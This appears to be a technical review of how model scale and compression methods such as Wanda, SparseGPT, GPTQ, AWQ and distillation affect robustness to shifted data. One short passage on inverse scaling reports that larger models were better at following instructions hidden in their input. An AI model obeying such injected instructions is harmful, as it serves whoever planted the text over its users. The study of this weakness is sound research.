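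- **Memorised text.** The prompt asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to prefer the famous ending, "fonder".
- **Imitation of human errors.** If John's having a pet means that he has a dog, and he has no dog, then he has no pet. Larger models rejected this valid conclusion, perhaps because people often make the same mistake in the training data.
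- **An easier task that looks similar.** Asked what a beagle is not, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options, larger models tended to choose "dog".
- **Misleading examples.** The prompt contains ten bets, in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, and asks whether each was the right decision. The last question describes a bad bet that happened to win, and larger models approved of it.

Like the altered rules that Wu and colleagues tested, many of these tasks put one unusual instruction in an otherwise familiar prompt. Such tasks are probably rare in pretraining data, although this is an assumption. The contest also can't show how often larger models do worse, because entrants searched for such cases. The organisers awarded no top prizes because many of the tasks did not demonstrate serious real-world consequences.

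Later tests reversed many of the trends. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that accuracy started to rise again on six of the eleven tasks with the largest PaLM model, which has 540 billion weights. McKenzie and colleagues count seven such tasks, but note that on three of them the largest PaLM still did worse than the smallest. Adding one worked example to the prompt made every trend in the PaLM tests U-shaped or flat.

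The beagle question shows why a trend might reverse. The smallest models can't handle the question format, so they answer at random and score about 50%. Somewhat larger ones identify a beagle as a dog but miss the "not", so they score below 50%. A still larger model may handle both and answer correctly. On this account, inverse scaling is a stage models pass through as they learn the harder task.

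GPT-4 fits this account on only some tasks. It was almost perfect on the argument about pets and scored 100% on the bets, but on the altered quotes it did worse than guessing and worse than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues had expected failures caused by memorised text to be harder to predict, because further training on text also strengthens memorisation.

Performance can also improve with size and then get worse, as it did on a task that tested whether models ignore instructions hidden in their input. Small models could not do the basic task. The largest models could, but they were also better at following the hidden instructions.

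Sometimes a larger model has both higher OOD accuracy and a wider gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. Researchers at OpenAI gave Codex, their programming model, code with subtle bugs to continue. Larger versions wrote more correct code than smaller ones, but the gap between their results after buggy code and after clean code also grew with size. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at imitating the quality of the code they are given. The largest version is still the best choice for a developer who expects buggy input.

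### Shortcuts in the prompt

In the task about bets, the outcome of each bet is a shortcut in the prompt. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested the use of such shortcuts more systematically. They put four labelled texts in each prompt and added a trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut", to those with one particular label. They then added the same trigger to test texts with a different label, so a model that relied on it would give the wrong answer.

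The table shows the accuracy of four OPT models before and after the researchers added the sentence.

| Model | Film reviews (SST-2) | Product reviews (CR) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1 → 68.3 | 90.1 → 40.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1 → 58.8 | 89.3 → 30.7 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5 → 69.9 | 89.0 → 39.8 |
| OPT-13B | 96.0 → 62.3 | 92.3 → 57.7 |

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, though not all of their results fit this pattern. They tested the OPT models on four datasets with each of two triggers, a word and a sentence. The largest model had the biggest drop in accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, but on product reviews with the sentence trigger it had the smallest drop and the highest final accuracy. Among the three smaller models, the drop did not grow steadily with size.

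The comparison of two GPT-2 models is also weaker than it looks. When the word was the trigger, the larger model lost 33.7 points on average and the smaller one lost only 1.0. But the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 50–52%, so it had learned almost nothing from the prompt for a shortcut to disrupt.

Even so, it makes sense that larger models would pick up more shortcuts. In the Google experiments, larger models were better at learning from a prompt's examples which label went with which kind of text. When the team reversed every label in the prompt, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 mostly followed the reversed labels and its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models hardly changed their answers. A model that learns more from its examples will probably also learn more of their accidental patterns. This could explain why size helped when the reviews in the prompt came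 from a different dataset and hurt when they contained a misleading sentence.

With only four examples, the prompt also doesn't determine which pattern the model should follow. The sentence predicts the label perfectly, and so does the opinion in the review. Most people would ignore the sentence because they know what a review is for, but a model that uses it is still consistent with the prompt.

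### Individual examples that larger models get wrong

A larger model can have higher average accuracy and still do worse on particular inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured how often this happens with BERT on MNLI and two other tasks. Comparing one small model with one large model would be misleading, because randomness in fine-tuning also changes a model's answers. Two copies of BERT Base that differed only in this randomness disagreed on about 8% of MNLI's sentence pairs, although their overall accuracies were only 0.1 points apart.

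To get around this, the researchers pretrained ten copies of BERT at each of five sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times. They combined the five fine-tuned versions of each copy, which left ten independent models per size. For every sentence pair, they calculated the share of models of each size that got it right.

For 4.22% of the pairs, this share was at least 40 percentage points lower for BERT Large than for BERT Mini, the smallest version. To estimate how many such differences arise by chance, the researchers made the same comparison between two mixed groups, each half Mini and half Large. The share differed by that much for only 0.35% of the pairs. BERT Large was therefore truly worse on at least 3.87% of the pairs, although its overall accuracy was ten percentage points higher.

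Wrong or debatable labels were more common among these pairs, but some had correct labels, so labelling errors don't explain all of them. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so the result is not direct evidence about OOD generalisation. But a shift that made such pairs much more common would reduce the larger model's advantage and could reverse it.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in newer models on ordinary benchmarks. Larger models did worse on 115 problems, which made up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. On these problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion weights scored 48% to 68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41% to 54%. If researchers choose problems because larger models failed them and then measure the difference on the same answers, some of the difference will be due to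 luck. They could estimate how much with fresh runs or a chance baseline like the one for BERT.

### What else differs between small and large models

Language models of different sizes often differ in other ways too. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, call a model "larger" if its training used more computation, whether it had more weights or saw more text. Their trends therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of data. Comparisons within the BERT or PaLM families avoid most of this problem. Llama 2 7B and 13B are also a closer match than models from different developers, but one pair can't establish a trend.

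Larger models also memorise training data more easily. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model ten times larger memorised roughly 19% more of its training data. If examples from either the in-distribution or the out-of-distribution test appear in the training data, they can therefore raise a larger model's score more than a smaller one's.

Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, can have as large an effect as size. In the tests with meaningless labels, the Google team also tried instruction-tuned versions of PaLM, which had been fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as instructions. The tuned version with 8 billion weights scored 9.6 points higher than the untuned version of the same size and almost matched the untuned version with 62 billion.

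Post-training can also make a model less likely to depart from familiar patterns. In one contest task, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistakes. Accuracy fell as models got larger, and it fell more steeply in two series of models that developers had fine-tuned using human ratings. Someone who compares a small pretrained model with a large assistant could mistake either effect for an effect of size.

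Current models can also differ in how long they reason before answering. More reasoning doesn't always help, and *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) introduces tasks on which it lowers accuracy. A fair comparison of sizes would therefore give each model the same amount of reasoning, or test each one at several amounts.

Scores near 100% or near chance can distort the gap between accuracy on familiar and shifted data. Suppose a small model falls from 80% to 70% under a shift and a large one falls from 98% to 94%. The large model's gap is four points and the small model's is ten, but the large model's error rate has tripled, from 2% to 6%, while the small model's has risen by half. On the logit scale, the large model's fall is about twice as big. A model that already scores near chance can't get much worse, so it may have almost no gap without being robust.

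## How compression works and the data it is fitted to

Compression reduces the memory or compute needed to run a trained model. Comparing the compressed model with the original avoids many of the problems of comparing small and large models that were trained separately. But most compression methods fit the compressed model to calibration data, which adds another reference distribution.

The main purpose of compression is to save memory. A model with 175 billion weights needs about 350 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight. Developers can compress a model by removing some of its weights (pruning), storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation) or training a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). Retraining a very large model after compression takes a lot of computation, so many pruning and quantisation methods avoid it.

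### Compressing one layer at a time

Nearly all of a language model's weights are in matrices that multiply the inputs to a layer. A typical method runs the calibration text through the model and compresses these matrices one after another. For each, it looks for a compressed matrix Ŵ that minimises

‖WX − ŴX‖²

Here W is the original weight matrix, X contains the inputs that reach the layer when the model processes the calibration text, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Ŵ must also satisfy a constraint, such as half its entries being zero. An error of zero would mean that compression did not change the layer's outputs for the calibration text.

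The objective rewards copying the dense model, including its mistakes, and doesn't use the correct answer to any task. Kinds of input that are common in the calibration text strongly influence Ŵ, while those that are absent have no influence.

### Removing individual weights

Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, removes the weights closest to zero and needs no calibration data. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) notes that it works for smaller networks but performs poorly on large models. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found that it preserved OPT-175B's accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and failed completely beyond 30%.

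One reason is that a few of the inputs to a layer in a large language model can be about 100 times larger than the others. A small weight on such an input can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. Wanda, the method that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore gives each weight the score

score = |weight| × norm of its input

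The norm is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over all the calibration tokens. Among the weights that feed the same output, Wanda removes those with the lowest scores and leaves the rest unchanged.

In an invented example, an output depends on two weights, 0.5 and 0.3, and one must be removed. In the calibration data, the input to the first weight has a norm of 1 and the input to the second has a norm of 4.

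| Weight | Calibration norm | Calibration score | Test norm | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 4 | 1.2 |

Magnitude pruning removes the 0.3 weight, and Wanda removes the 0.5 weight. Wanda makes the better choice on the calibration data, because removing a single weight adds the square of its score to the layer's error, which is 0.25 for the 0.5 weight and 1.44 for the 0.3 weight. But if the input norm for the 0.5 weight rises from 1 to 5 on the test data and the other norm stays the same, removing the 0.5 weight adds 6.25 to the error. Wanda's choice is the worse one whenever that input norm exceeds 2.4.

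SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes. Suppose the first input in the example is always a quarter of the second in the calibration data. After removing the 0.5, SparseGPT can raise the other weight from 0.3 to 0.425, and the output stays the same. This works only while the two inputs keep that relationship. If a test input has 0 for the first value and 4 for the second, the dense model's output is 1.2. Wanda's version also gives 1.2, but SparseGPT's gives 1.7.

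SparseGPT and Wanda often perform similarly. The table shows the average accuracy Sun and colleagues measured across seven tasks for two LLaMA models at 50% sparsity.

| Method | 7B, free choice | 7B, 2:4 | 65B, free choice | 65B, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 59.99 | 59.99 | 66.97 | 66.97 |
| Magnitude | 46.94 | 44.73 | 62.74 | 61.28 |
| SparseGPT | 54.94 | 50.60 | 66.30 | 62.57 |
| Wanda | 54.21 | 48.53 | 66.67 | 62.84 |

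2:4 sparsity requires a pruning method to remove two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern that some Nvidia chips can process faster. A 7B model pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda retains 90% of the dense model's accuracy without this rule and 81% with it, so a sparsity percentage doesn't fully describe how much a model has been compressed. Larger models also lose less accuracy. When Wanda removes half the weights without the 2:4 rule, the 7B model loses almost six points and the 65B model loses only 0.3.

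Newer methods build on both ideas. *Fast and Effective Weight Update for Pruned Large Language Models* (2024) uses Wanda's score to choose which weights to remove, then adjusts the remaining ones. *Thanos* (2025) prunes a matrix in blocks.

### Removing layers and other large units

Structured pruning removes whole matrix rows or columns, attention heads (units that combine information from different words) or layers. This leaves a smaller ordinary network, which runs faster on any hardware.

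A language model can still run without one of its layers because each layer adds its output to a running total. If a developer deletes a layer, the total passes to the next one. Developers can delete the layers that change the total least on a calibration sample, or test which layers are not needed for a particular task.

Removing large units from a model usually does more harm than removing the same number of weights individually, because it removes useful weights along with useless ones. Developers therefore often retrain the model afterwards.

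### Storing weights with fewer bits

Quantisation keeps every weight but rounds it. A common rule is

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits and max|w| is the largest weight in a group that shares the same step size Δ. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.2 at 3 bits. A weight of 0.33 becomes 0.3 at 4 bits and 0.4 at 3 bits.

GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) uses the layerwise objective to improve on simple rounding. It rounds the weights in order and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far. Suppose two weights, 0.33 and 0.24, always have equal inputs in the calibration data and are rounded to the nearest 0.1. Simple rounding gives 0.3 and 0.2, so their sum falls from 0.57 to 0.5. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3, raises the second to 0.27 to compensate, and rounds that to 0.3.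 The sum is then 0.6, which is closer to 0.57. However, if a test input uses only the second weight, GPTQ's error is larger than that of simple rounding, at 0.06 compared with 0.04.

GPTQ can compress a model with 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four hours on one GPU. *G²PTQ* (2026) still uses it as a baseline for a newer method.

*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) protects the weights whose inputs are large. It multiplies them by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. For example, with a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.33 rounds to 0.3, an error of 0.03. With a factor of 2, the weight becomes 0.66, which rounds to 0.7. Dividing the input by 2 makes this equivalent to a weight of 0.35, so the error falls to 0.02. A factor that is too large can increase the step for the whole group, which makes rounding less accurate for the other weights.

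AWQ can do much better than simple rounding at 3 bits. On Wikipedia text, simple rounding raised OPT-6.7B's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, from 10.86 to 23.54, while AWQ raised it only to 11.39.

Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can overfit the calibration data, and that AWQ avoids this because it uses only the average size of each input to decide which weights to protect. AWQ still depends on the calibration data, since it chooses the scaling strength that gives the smallest error on that data.

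### Training a smaller model to imitate a larger one

In distillation, the small model learns from the large model's probabilities, not just from the correct next word. If the large model gives "dog" a probability of 70% and "puppy" 25%, the small model learns that both words fit. The training text takes the place of calibration data, but there is usually far more of it. The small model can still copy the large one closely on that text and differ from it elsewhere.

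Developers can also combine the methods, as in *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which uses structured pruning and distillation to compress a Polish language model.

### How much the choice of sample matters

Compression methods typically use about 128 calibration passages from web text or pretraining data, and their developers had generally considered the exact choice of passages unimportant. Williams and Aletras (2023) tested this in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, using nine models from the LLaMA, Vicuna and OPT families. They drew ten calibration sets from each of five sources and used each set to compress every model with four methods, which gave 1,800 compressed models. The methods were SparseGPT and Wanda with 2:4 sparsity, and GPTQ and SpQR at 4 bits. SpQR stores the most sensitive weights at higher precision.

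Even calibration sets from the same source could give different results. When SparseGPT pruned LLaMA-7B using ten different calibration sets from C4, accuracy on the yes/no questions in BoolQ ranged from 66.4% to 73.0%. On RTE, a small inference test, it ranged from 52.7% to 61.7%. Part of the RTE range may be noise because the test has few questions. Still, someone who tests one pruned model on one dataset could mistake the effect of an unlucky calibration set for an effect of pruning.

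The averages over ten tasks were more stable. The table shows the results for LLaMA-7B, averaged over the ten samples from each source.

| Calibration source | GPTQ, accuracy | SparseGPT, accuracy | SparseGPT, perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 64.3 | 64.3 | 5.68 |
| C4 (web text) | 63.2 | 53.9 | 11.06 |
| News articles | 63.1 | 52.5 | 11.32 |
| RedPajama (mixed) | 63.2 | 53.3 | 10.71 |
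| RefinedWeb (web text) | 63.3 | 54.0 | 10.91 |
| Wikipedia | 63.2 | 52.0 | 9.96 |

Calibrating SparseGPT on Wikipedia gave the best predictions of Wikipedia text but the lowest accuracy on the tasks. The same happened in five of the six LLaMA and Vicuna models, though not in the OPT models. One would expect this if the pruned model keeps more of what the calibration text uses at the expense of other skills. Perplexity on Wikipedia is therefore a poor way to choose a calibration set for other uses.

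The source of the calibration data mattered much less for GPTQ. Across all 50 calibration sets, the gap between the best and worst average accuracy was 0.9 to 1.6 points for GPTQ, depending on the model, and 2.4 to 4.8 points for SparseGPT. But these versions of GPTQ also did much less damage overall, so the comparison doesn't show that quantisation is less sensitive than pruning when both do the same amount of damage. Wanda, which doesn't adjust the remaining weights, had a gap of 0.6 to 2.9 points. It was less sensitive than SparseGPT but usually less accurate, so a method that depends more on its calibration data can still be the better choice.

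### When a closer fit makes the model worse

Reducing the layerwise error further doesn't always help. In *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models*, Shin and colleagues (2024) pruned LLaMA-7B to 50% sparsity, then trained the remaining weights to reproduce the dense model's outputs on 256 passages from C4, first in single layers and then in larger units. In the third version below, each block of layers is also trained on the inputs it would have received in the dense model. The last version trains overlapping pairs of blocks together. The table gives the results for pruning with Wanda.

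| What the training fits | Calibration error | Average perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 3.56 | 9.77 | 54.24 |
| Blocks of layers | 1.33 | 9.02 | 55.14 |
| Blocks with the dense model's inputs | 0.51 | 8.83 | 56.22 |
| Overlapping pairs of blocks | 0.38 | 9.18 | 55.94 |

The first two improvements helped. The last one lowered the calibration error but raised perplexity and slightly reduced accuracy. On Wikipedia text, the error in copying the dense model rose from 2.23 to 2.48, a small sign of overfitting.

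Perplexity also rose from 8.56 to 8.72 on unseen passages from C4. The calibration data came from C4 too, so at least part of the problem was the small size of the sample rather than a difference in source. The 125-million-weight OPT model did not show this overfitting. Shin and colleagues suggest that larger models overfit more easily because they have many more weights to adjust with the same amount of data.

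Retraining the remaining weights can also compensate for removing the wrong ones. After magnitude pruning, retraining raised average accuracy from 46.93% to as much as 54.65%, slightly above Wanda's result without the improved training. With SparseGPT, which already adjusts the remaining weights, accuracy fell from 55.49% to about 55% after retraining, even though perplexity improved.

One remedy is to generate additional calibration text with the dense model. This text does not have to be collected, and it may resemble the pretraining data more closely. Using more of it reduced perplexity and error on unseen text, although some passages were far from normal English.

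### Quantised models calibrated on different datasets

If a developer knows how people will use a model, it seems sensible to calibrate on similar data. *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Quantized LLMs* (2024) tested this with GPTQ, SpQR, AWQ and SmoothQuant, which also quantises the inputs to each layer. For English, the researchers quantised Llama 2 7B to 3 and 4 bits. They calibrated on data from each BOSS dataset and tested on all the datasets for the same task.

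Matching the calibration set to the test often failed to give the best result. The question-answering tests with one worked example in the prompt allow 24 fairly clean comparisons of four calibration sets, using GPTQ, SpQR and AWQ at both precisions. The matching set gave the best result in ten, compared with six expected by chance. But NewsQA was a good calibration set in general and was best in 14, including all six tests on NewsQA itself. On the other three datasets, the matching set was best in only four of 18 comparisons, about what chance would give.

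These tests also partly support the claim that AWQ depends less on its calibration data. At 4 bits, GPTQ's score on SearchQA ranged from 56.04 to 62.17 depending on the calibration set, while AWQ's ranged from 47.24 to 49.37. AWQ's score varied less, but GPTQ scored higher with every calibration set.

Many of the other results are harder to interpret. The 4-bit GPTQ model scored 0.36% on MNLI without worked examples, where guessing among three labels would give about 33%. It probably failed to answer in the required format, since three examples in the prompt raised the score to 49.69%. The paper mentions differences of up to 70 points between calibration sets, but the largest depends on a score of 90.35% for toxic comments. The same score appears for three test sets with the same calibration data, which suggests an error.

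The researchers also quantised Baichuan2 7B, a Chinese model, and tested it on two Chinese exam collections, C-EVAL and CMMLU. They concluded that matching the calibration data to the test generally helped here. At 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ, SpQR and AWQ, the matching set gave the better score in 26 of 36 comparisons on C-EVAL but only 18 of 36 on CMMLU, with two ties. The effect of matching looks weak, or C-EVAL may have been the better calibration set in general.

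Calibrating on one subject and testing on another produced no clear pattern, but the choice of calibration subject could still matter at 3 bits. With five worked examples in the prompt, a model compressed to 3 bits with GPTQ scored 51.9% on social science questions after calibration on social science and 42.5% after calibration on the humanities. At 4 bits, the scores were almost equal (58.8% and 58.9%).

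On a separate set of 26 English datasets, with C4 as the calibration data, quantising to 3 or 4 bits usually reduced performance only slightly, and some 4-bit models outperformed the original. With GPTQ, accuracy on the science questions in SciQ fell from 96% at 4 bits to 69% at 2 bits when the prompt included five examples, and from 91% to 51% when it included none.

The experiments that varied the calibration data do not include the original models' scores, so they can show which calibration set worked best but not whether quantisation caused an additional loss on OOD data. UniComp, a later comparison of compression methods, also considers calibration data chosen for reasoning.

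### Protecting weak domains during retraining

Structured pruning often harms some kinds of text more than others, and retraining repairs them at different speeds. Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *DRPruning*, tried to even this out by changing the mix of training data. Their approach is based on distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the model with the smallest loss under the least favourable mix:

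min over θ of max over q in Q of Σ qᵢ · ℓᵢ(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, ℓᵢ is its loss on domain i, qᵢ is that domain's share of the data, and Q is the set of mixes allowed. Without limits on Q, the worst mix would contain only the domain with the highest loss, even if that domain is simply harder to predict. DRPruning therefore uses each domain's progress so far to predict how low its loss can go, and draws more data from domains whose loss is still far above that prediction. It also keeps each mix close to a reference mix, which it gradually moves towards the weaker domains.

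The researchers pruned Llama 2 7B to 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights using 0.4 billion tokens of text, then trained the pruned models on another 50 billion tokens. They compared DRPruning with Sheared Llama, an earlier method that also adjusts the data mix, using similar data for both.

| Average score | 1.3B, Sheared Llama | 1.3B, DRPruning | 2.7B, Sheared Llama | 2.7B, DRPruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
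| 15 tasks, just after pruning | 34.85 | 35.60 | 39.98 | 40.18 |
| 15 tasks, after further training | 46.18 | 46.99 | 50.72 | 51.63 |
| Choosing the right continuation, seven domains | 47.64 | 64.04 | 79.61 | 86.00 |

The gains on the 15 tasks were less than a point, and both pruned models remained well below the dense model's score of 58.25. The method worked roughly as intended on the training domains. For the 1.3B model, it raised Wikipedia's share of the data from 4.5% to 18.4%. The loss on Wikipedia was 0.123 lower than with a fixed mix, and no other domain's loss was more than 0.03 higher.

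The large gains in choosing continuations are less convincing evidence of robustness to new data, because all seven domains were also in the training data. The test therefore measures how evenly the model performs on familiar sources. The 2.7B model also did worse than Sheared Llama on two of the domains, including scientific papers from arXiv, where it scored 79.50% and Sheared Llama scored 93.75%.

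In a multilingual test, DRPruning beat Sheared Llama's method by 1.50 points on average, but both were applied to an unpruned model, Qwen2 1.5B. When the researchers instead pruned Qwen2 7B to 1.8 billion weights and retrained it with DRPruning, it scored 51.87, slightly below the smaller unpruned model's 52.35. The adjusted data mix may therefore help models in general rather than correct a weakness specific to pruned ones.

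### Two opposing predictions

The way compression works suggests that it could remove rarely used abilities. Suppose two inputs to a layer have equal weights. Over 100 calibration tokens, the first input is always 1, while the second is 5 once and 0 otherwise. Their norms are 10 and 5, so Wanda removes the second input's weight before the first's, even though the second input has five times the effect when it is active. If that input is active mainly in an uncommon language or an unusual kind of problem, the pruned model may do almost as well as before on ordinary text but much worse on those cases. Its OOD accuracy would then fall by more than expected from its ID accuracy.

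The opposite prediction is that compression removes components that fit the training data too closely. A dense model may have memorised sentences or learned shortcuts, such as the word-overlap rule in MNLI. Removing these could lower ID accuracy but leave OOD accuracy unchanged or improve it.

The layerwise objective gives little reason to expect this second result, because it favours keeping whatever the dense model uses on the calibration data. A word-overlap shortcut would be active on many MNLI pairs, so calibrating on MNLI would tend to preserve it. The result is more plausible if memorised details depend on many weights with low scores, or if developers choose what to remove by testing the model on OOD examples.

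Both predictions could be true of the same model. Compression might remove its ability to use an uncommon language as well as a shortcut it had learned. What is lost also depends on the compression method and rate. Rounding weights to 4 bits changes most of them slightly, whereas deleting a layer removes everything that layer does.

To test the predictions, researchers need the ID and OOD scores of both the dense and the compressed model. If the compressed model has higher OOD accuracy than the dense one across several calibration samples, that supports the second prediction. A smaller ID–OOD gap is not enough to support it, because random errors can also shrink the gap.

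## Early evidence from pruned and distilled networks

Researchers looked for both effects in image classifiers and BERT before methods such as SparseGPT made it practical to prune language models with billions of weights. This work dates from 2019 to 2022 and used networks that are tiny by current standards, so it is now mainly useful as a source of hypotheses about larger models. Most studies found additional losses on shifted inputs, but some pruned networks became more robust than the dense originals.

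### What pruned image classifiers lose

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 dense copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 30 pruned copies at each of several sparsities, removing the smallest weights gradually during training. At 90% sparsity, average accuracy fell only from 76.68% to 72.60%, but in 637 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average change.

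To find the images behind these changes, Hooker and colleagues compared the most common answer of the 30 dense models with that of the 30 pruned models. They called an image a "pruning identified exemplar", or PIE, if the two answers differed. At 90% sparsity, 5,136 of the 50,000 test images were PIEs. These images were hard even before pruning, as a dense model got only 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all images. Volunteers who looked at a sample judged that 44% of the PIEs required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the other images. They judged that 20% of the PIEs had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Hooker and colleagues suspect that large networks use much of their spare capacity on rare and unusual images.

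Some PIEs are probably borderline examples whose classification changes easily. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 left accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.65%, but still produced 2,019 PIEs, more than the 1,819 produced by pruning 30% of the weights. But the count at 90% sparsity is too high for chance to be the main explanation.

The same researchers tested the pruned models on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet's test images. The table shows some of the results, with the losses and retention calculated from their accuracies.

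| Test images | Dense | 90% sparsity | Loss in points | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ID) | 76.68 | 72.60 | 4.08 | 94.7% |
| Changed brightness | 69.49 | 64.12 | 5.37 | 92.3% |
| Changed contrast | 42.30 | 38.04 | 4.26 | 89.9% |
| Zoom blur | 37.16 | 31.78 | 5.38 | 85.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.43 | 32.88 | 12.55 | 72.4% |
| Impulse noise | 42.23 | 25.29 | 16.94 | 59.9% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning greatly increases a network's sensitivity to corruption. This is clearly true for noise. On the nine other corruptions with published accuracies, pruning lowered accuracy by 4.0 to 6.0 points, close to the loss on ordinary images. These losses look worse when measured by retention because the dense model's accuracy was already lower on corrupted images. On the logit scale, the losses under noise are 2.5 to 3.6 times the loss on ordinary images, while the other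 nine range from smaller than that loss to slightly larger.

The results on ImageNet-A, a set of images selected to fool a ResNet-50, are even easier to misread. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by 60% in relative terms, but only from 0.89% to 0.36%, or from about 67 correct answers out of 7,500 to about 27.

### How much pruning a network tolerates

Another way to look for an additional loss is to measure how much of a network developers can prune before its accuracy falls. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) defines a network's "prune potential" on a given kind of data as the largest share of its weights that can be removed without raising its error on that data by more than half a percentage point. The pruning procedure removes some weights, retrains the network on the full original schedule and repeats.

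The table gives the prune potential on ordinary images and its average over corrupted ones. The last column is for removing whole filters, the units that detect patterns in an image.

| Network | Training data | Single weights | Whole filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% → 66.7% | 65.0% → 55.3% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% → 80.9% | 85.4% → 66.3% |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% → 95.7% | 86.2% → 75.7% |
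| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 85.8% → 63.6% | 13.7% → 13.5% |

VGG16 and WRN16-8 look equally easy to prune on ordinary images, but VGG16 tolerates much less pruning on corrupted ones. The effect also varies widely between types of corruption, which the averages don't show. ResNet20's prune potential fell almost to zero under some kinds of noise but changed little under JPEG compression.

A lower prune potential on shifted data doesn't always mean that pruning does special damage there. If the trend between ID and OOD accuracy has a slope of 1.5, a network that loses 0.4 points on ordinary images should lose 0.6 on corrupted ones. It then stays within the half-point limit on ordinary images but exceeds it on corrupted ones, even though it is exactly on the trend.

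Retraining also makes the limit easier to meet on ordinary images. The VGG16 with 98% of its weights removed had an error about one point lower than the original's, probably because it had been trained for many more rounds. If the extra training helps less on corrupted images, the prune potential on those images will be lower for that reason alone.

Liebenwein and colleagues also measured the ID–OOD gap, which they call "excess error". In a pruned ResNet20, the gap was up to two or three points wider than in the original, and it tended to widen as they removed more weights. They advise developers not to prune at all if unexpected shifts may occur.

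They then tested whether the problem was a lack of capacity by adding nine kinds of corruption to the training images of both the dense and the pruned networks. ResNet20 could then lose about 85% of its weights without harm on this wider training distribution, so a sparse network was large enough to handle these corruptions. But the prune potential was still much lower for some of the corruptions left out of training, even though they were of the same broad types as the nine.

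### Pruned and distilled versions of BERT

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison for text in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks and chose OOD tests where common shortcuts fail.

- **MNLI** is the inference task from earlier, with HANS as its OOD test.
- **FEVER** asks whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Its two OOD tests, Sym1 and Sym2, counter shortcuts based on the wording of the claim alone.
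- **QQP** asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Its OOD tests, PAWS-Wiki and PAWS-QQP, contain pairs that share many words but may differ in meaning.

Du and colleagues pruned models by removing the smallest weights during fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned four models with 66 million weights each, compared with BERT-base's 109 million. Two of these, DistilBERT and MiniLM, are distilled from BERT-base. The other two are BERT-base's first six layers and a six-layer model pretrained from scratch, without compression.

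The first row below gives BERT-base's accuracy, and the other rows give the change from it in percentage points, calculated from the published scores. Each score is the average of three runs.

| Model | MNLI (ID) | HANS | QQP (ID) | PAWS-Wiki | PAWS-QQP | FEVER (ID) | Sym1 | Sym2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 59.8 | 90.9 | 48.9 | 34.7 | 86.2 | 58.9 | 64.5 |
| 20% sparsity | +0.2 | −4.3 | −0.2 | −1.7 | −1.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +0.1 |
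| 40% sparsity | −0.2 | −5.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 | −2.3 | +0.2 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| 60% sparsity | −0.8 | −7.0 | −0.7 | −3.0 | −2.9 | +0.1 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| 70% sparsity | −2.4 | −7.6 | −1.4 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −0.3 | −2.3 | −1.2 |
| DistilBERT | −1.9 | −8.6 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −7.0 | −4.1 |
| MiniLM | −1.1 | −8.4 | −1.0 | −2.1 | −3.7 | −2.0 | −5.5 | −3.8 |
| First six layers | −3.4 | −8.2 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −2.3 | −1.8 | −6.3 | −4.1 |
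| Six layers from scratch | −2.6 | −7.6 | −0.9 | −2.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −4.2 | −1.9 |

The pruned models did worse relative to BERT-base on the OOD test than on the matching ID test in all 20 comparisons. The two distilled models did so in eight of ten comparisons, and the exceptions were DistilBERT's results on the two PAWS sets.

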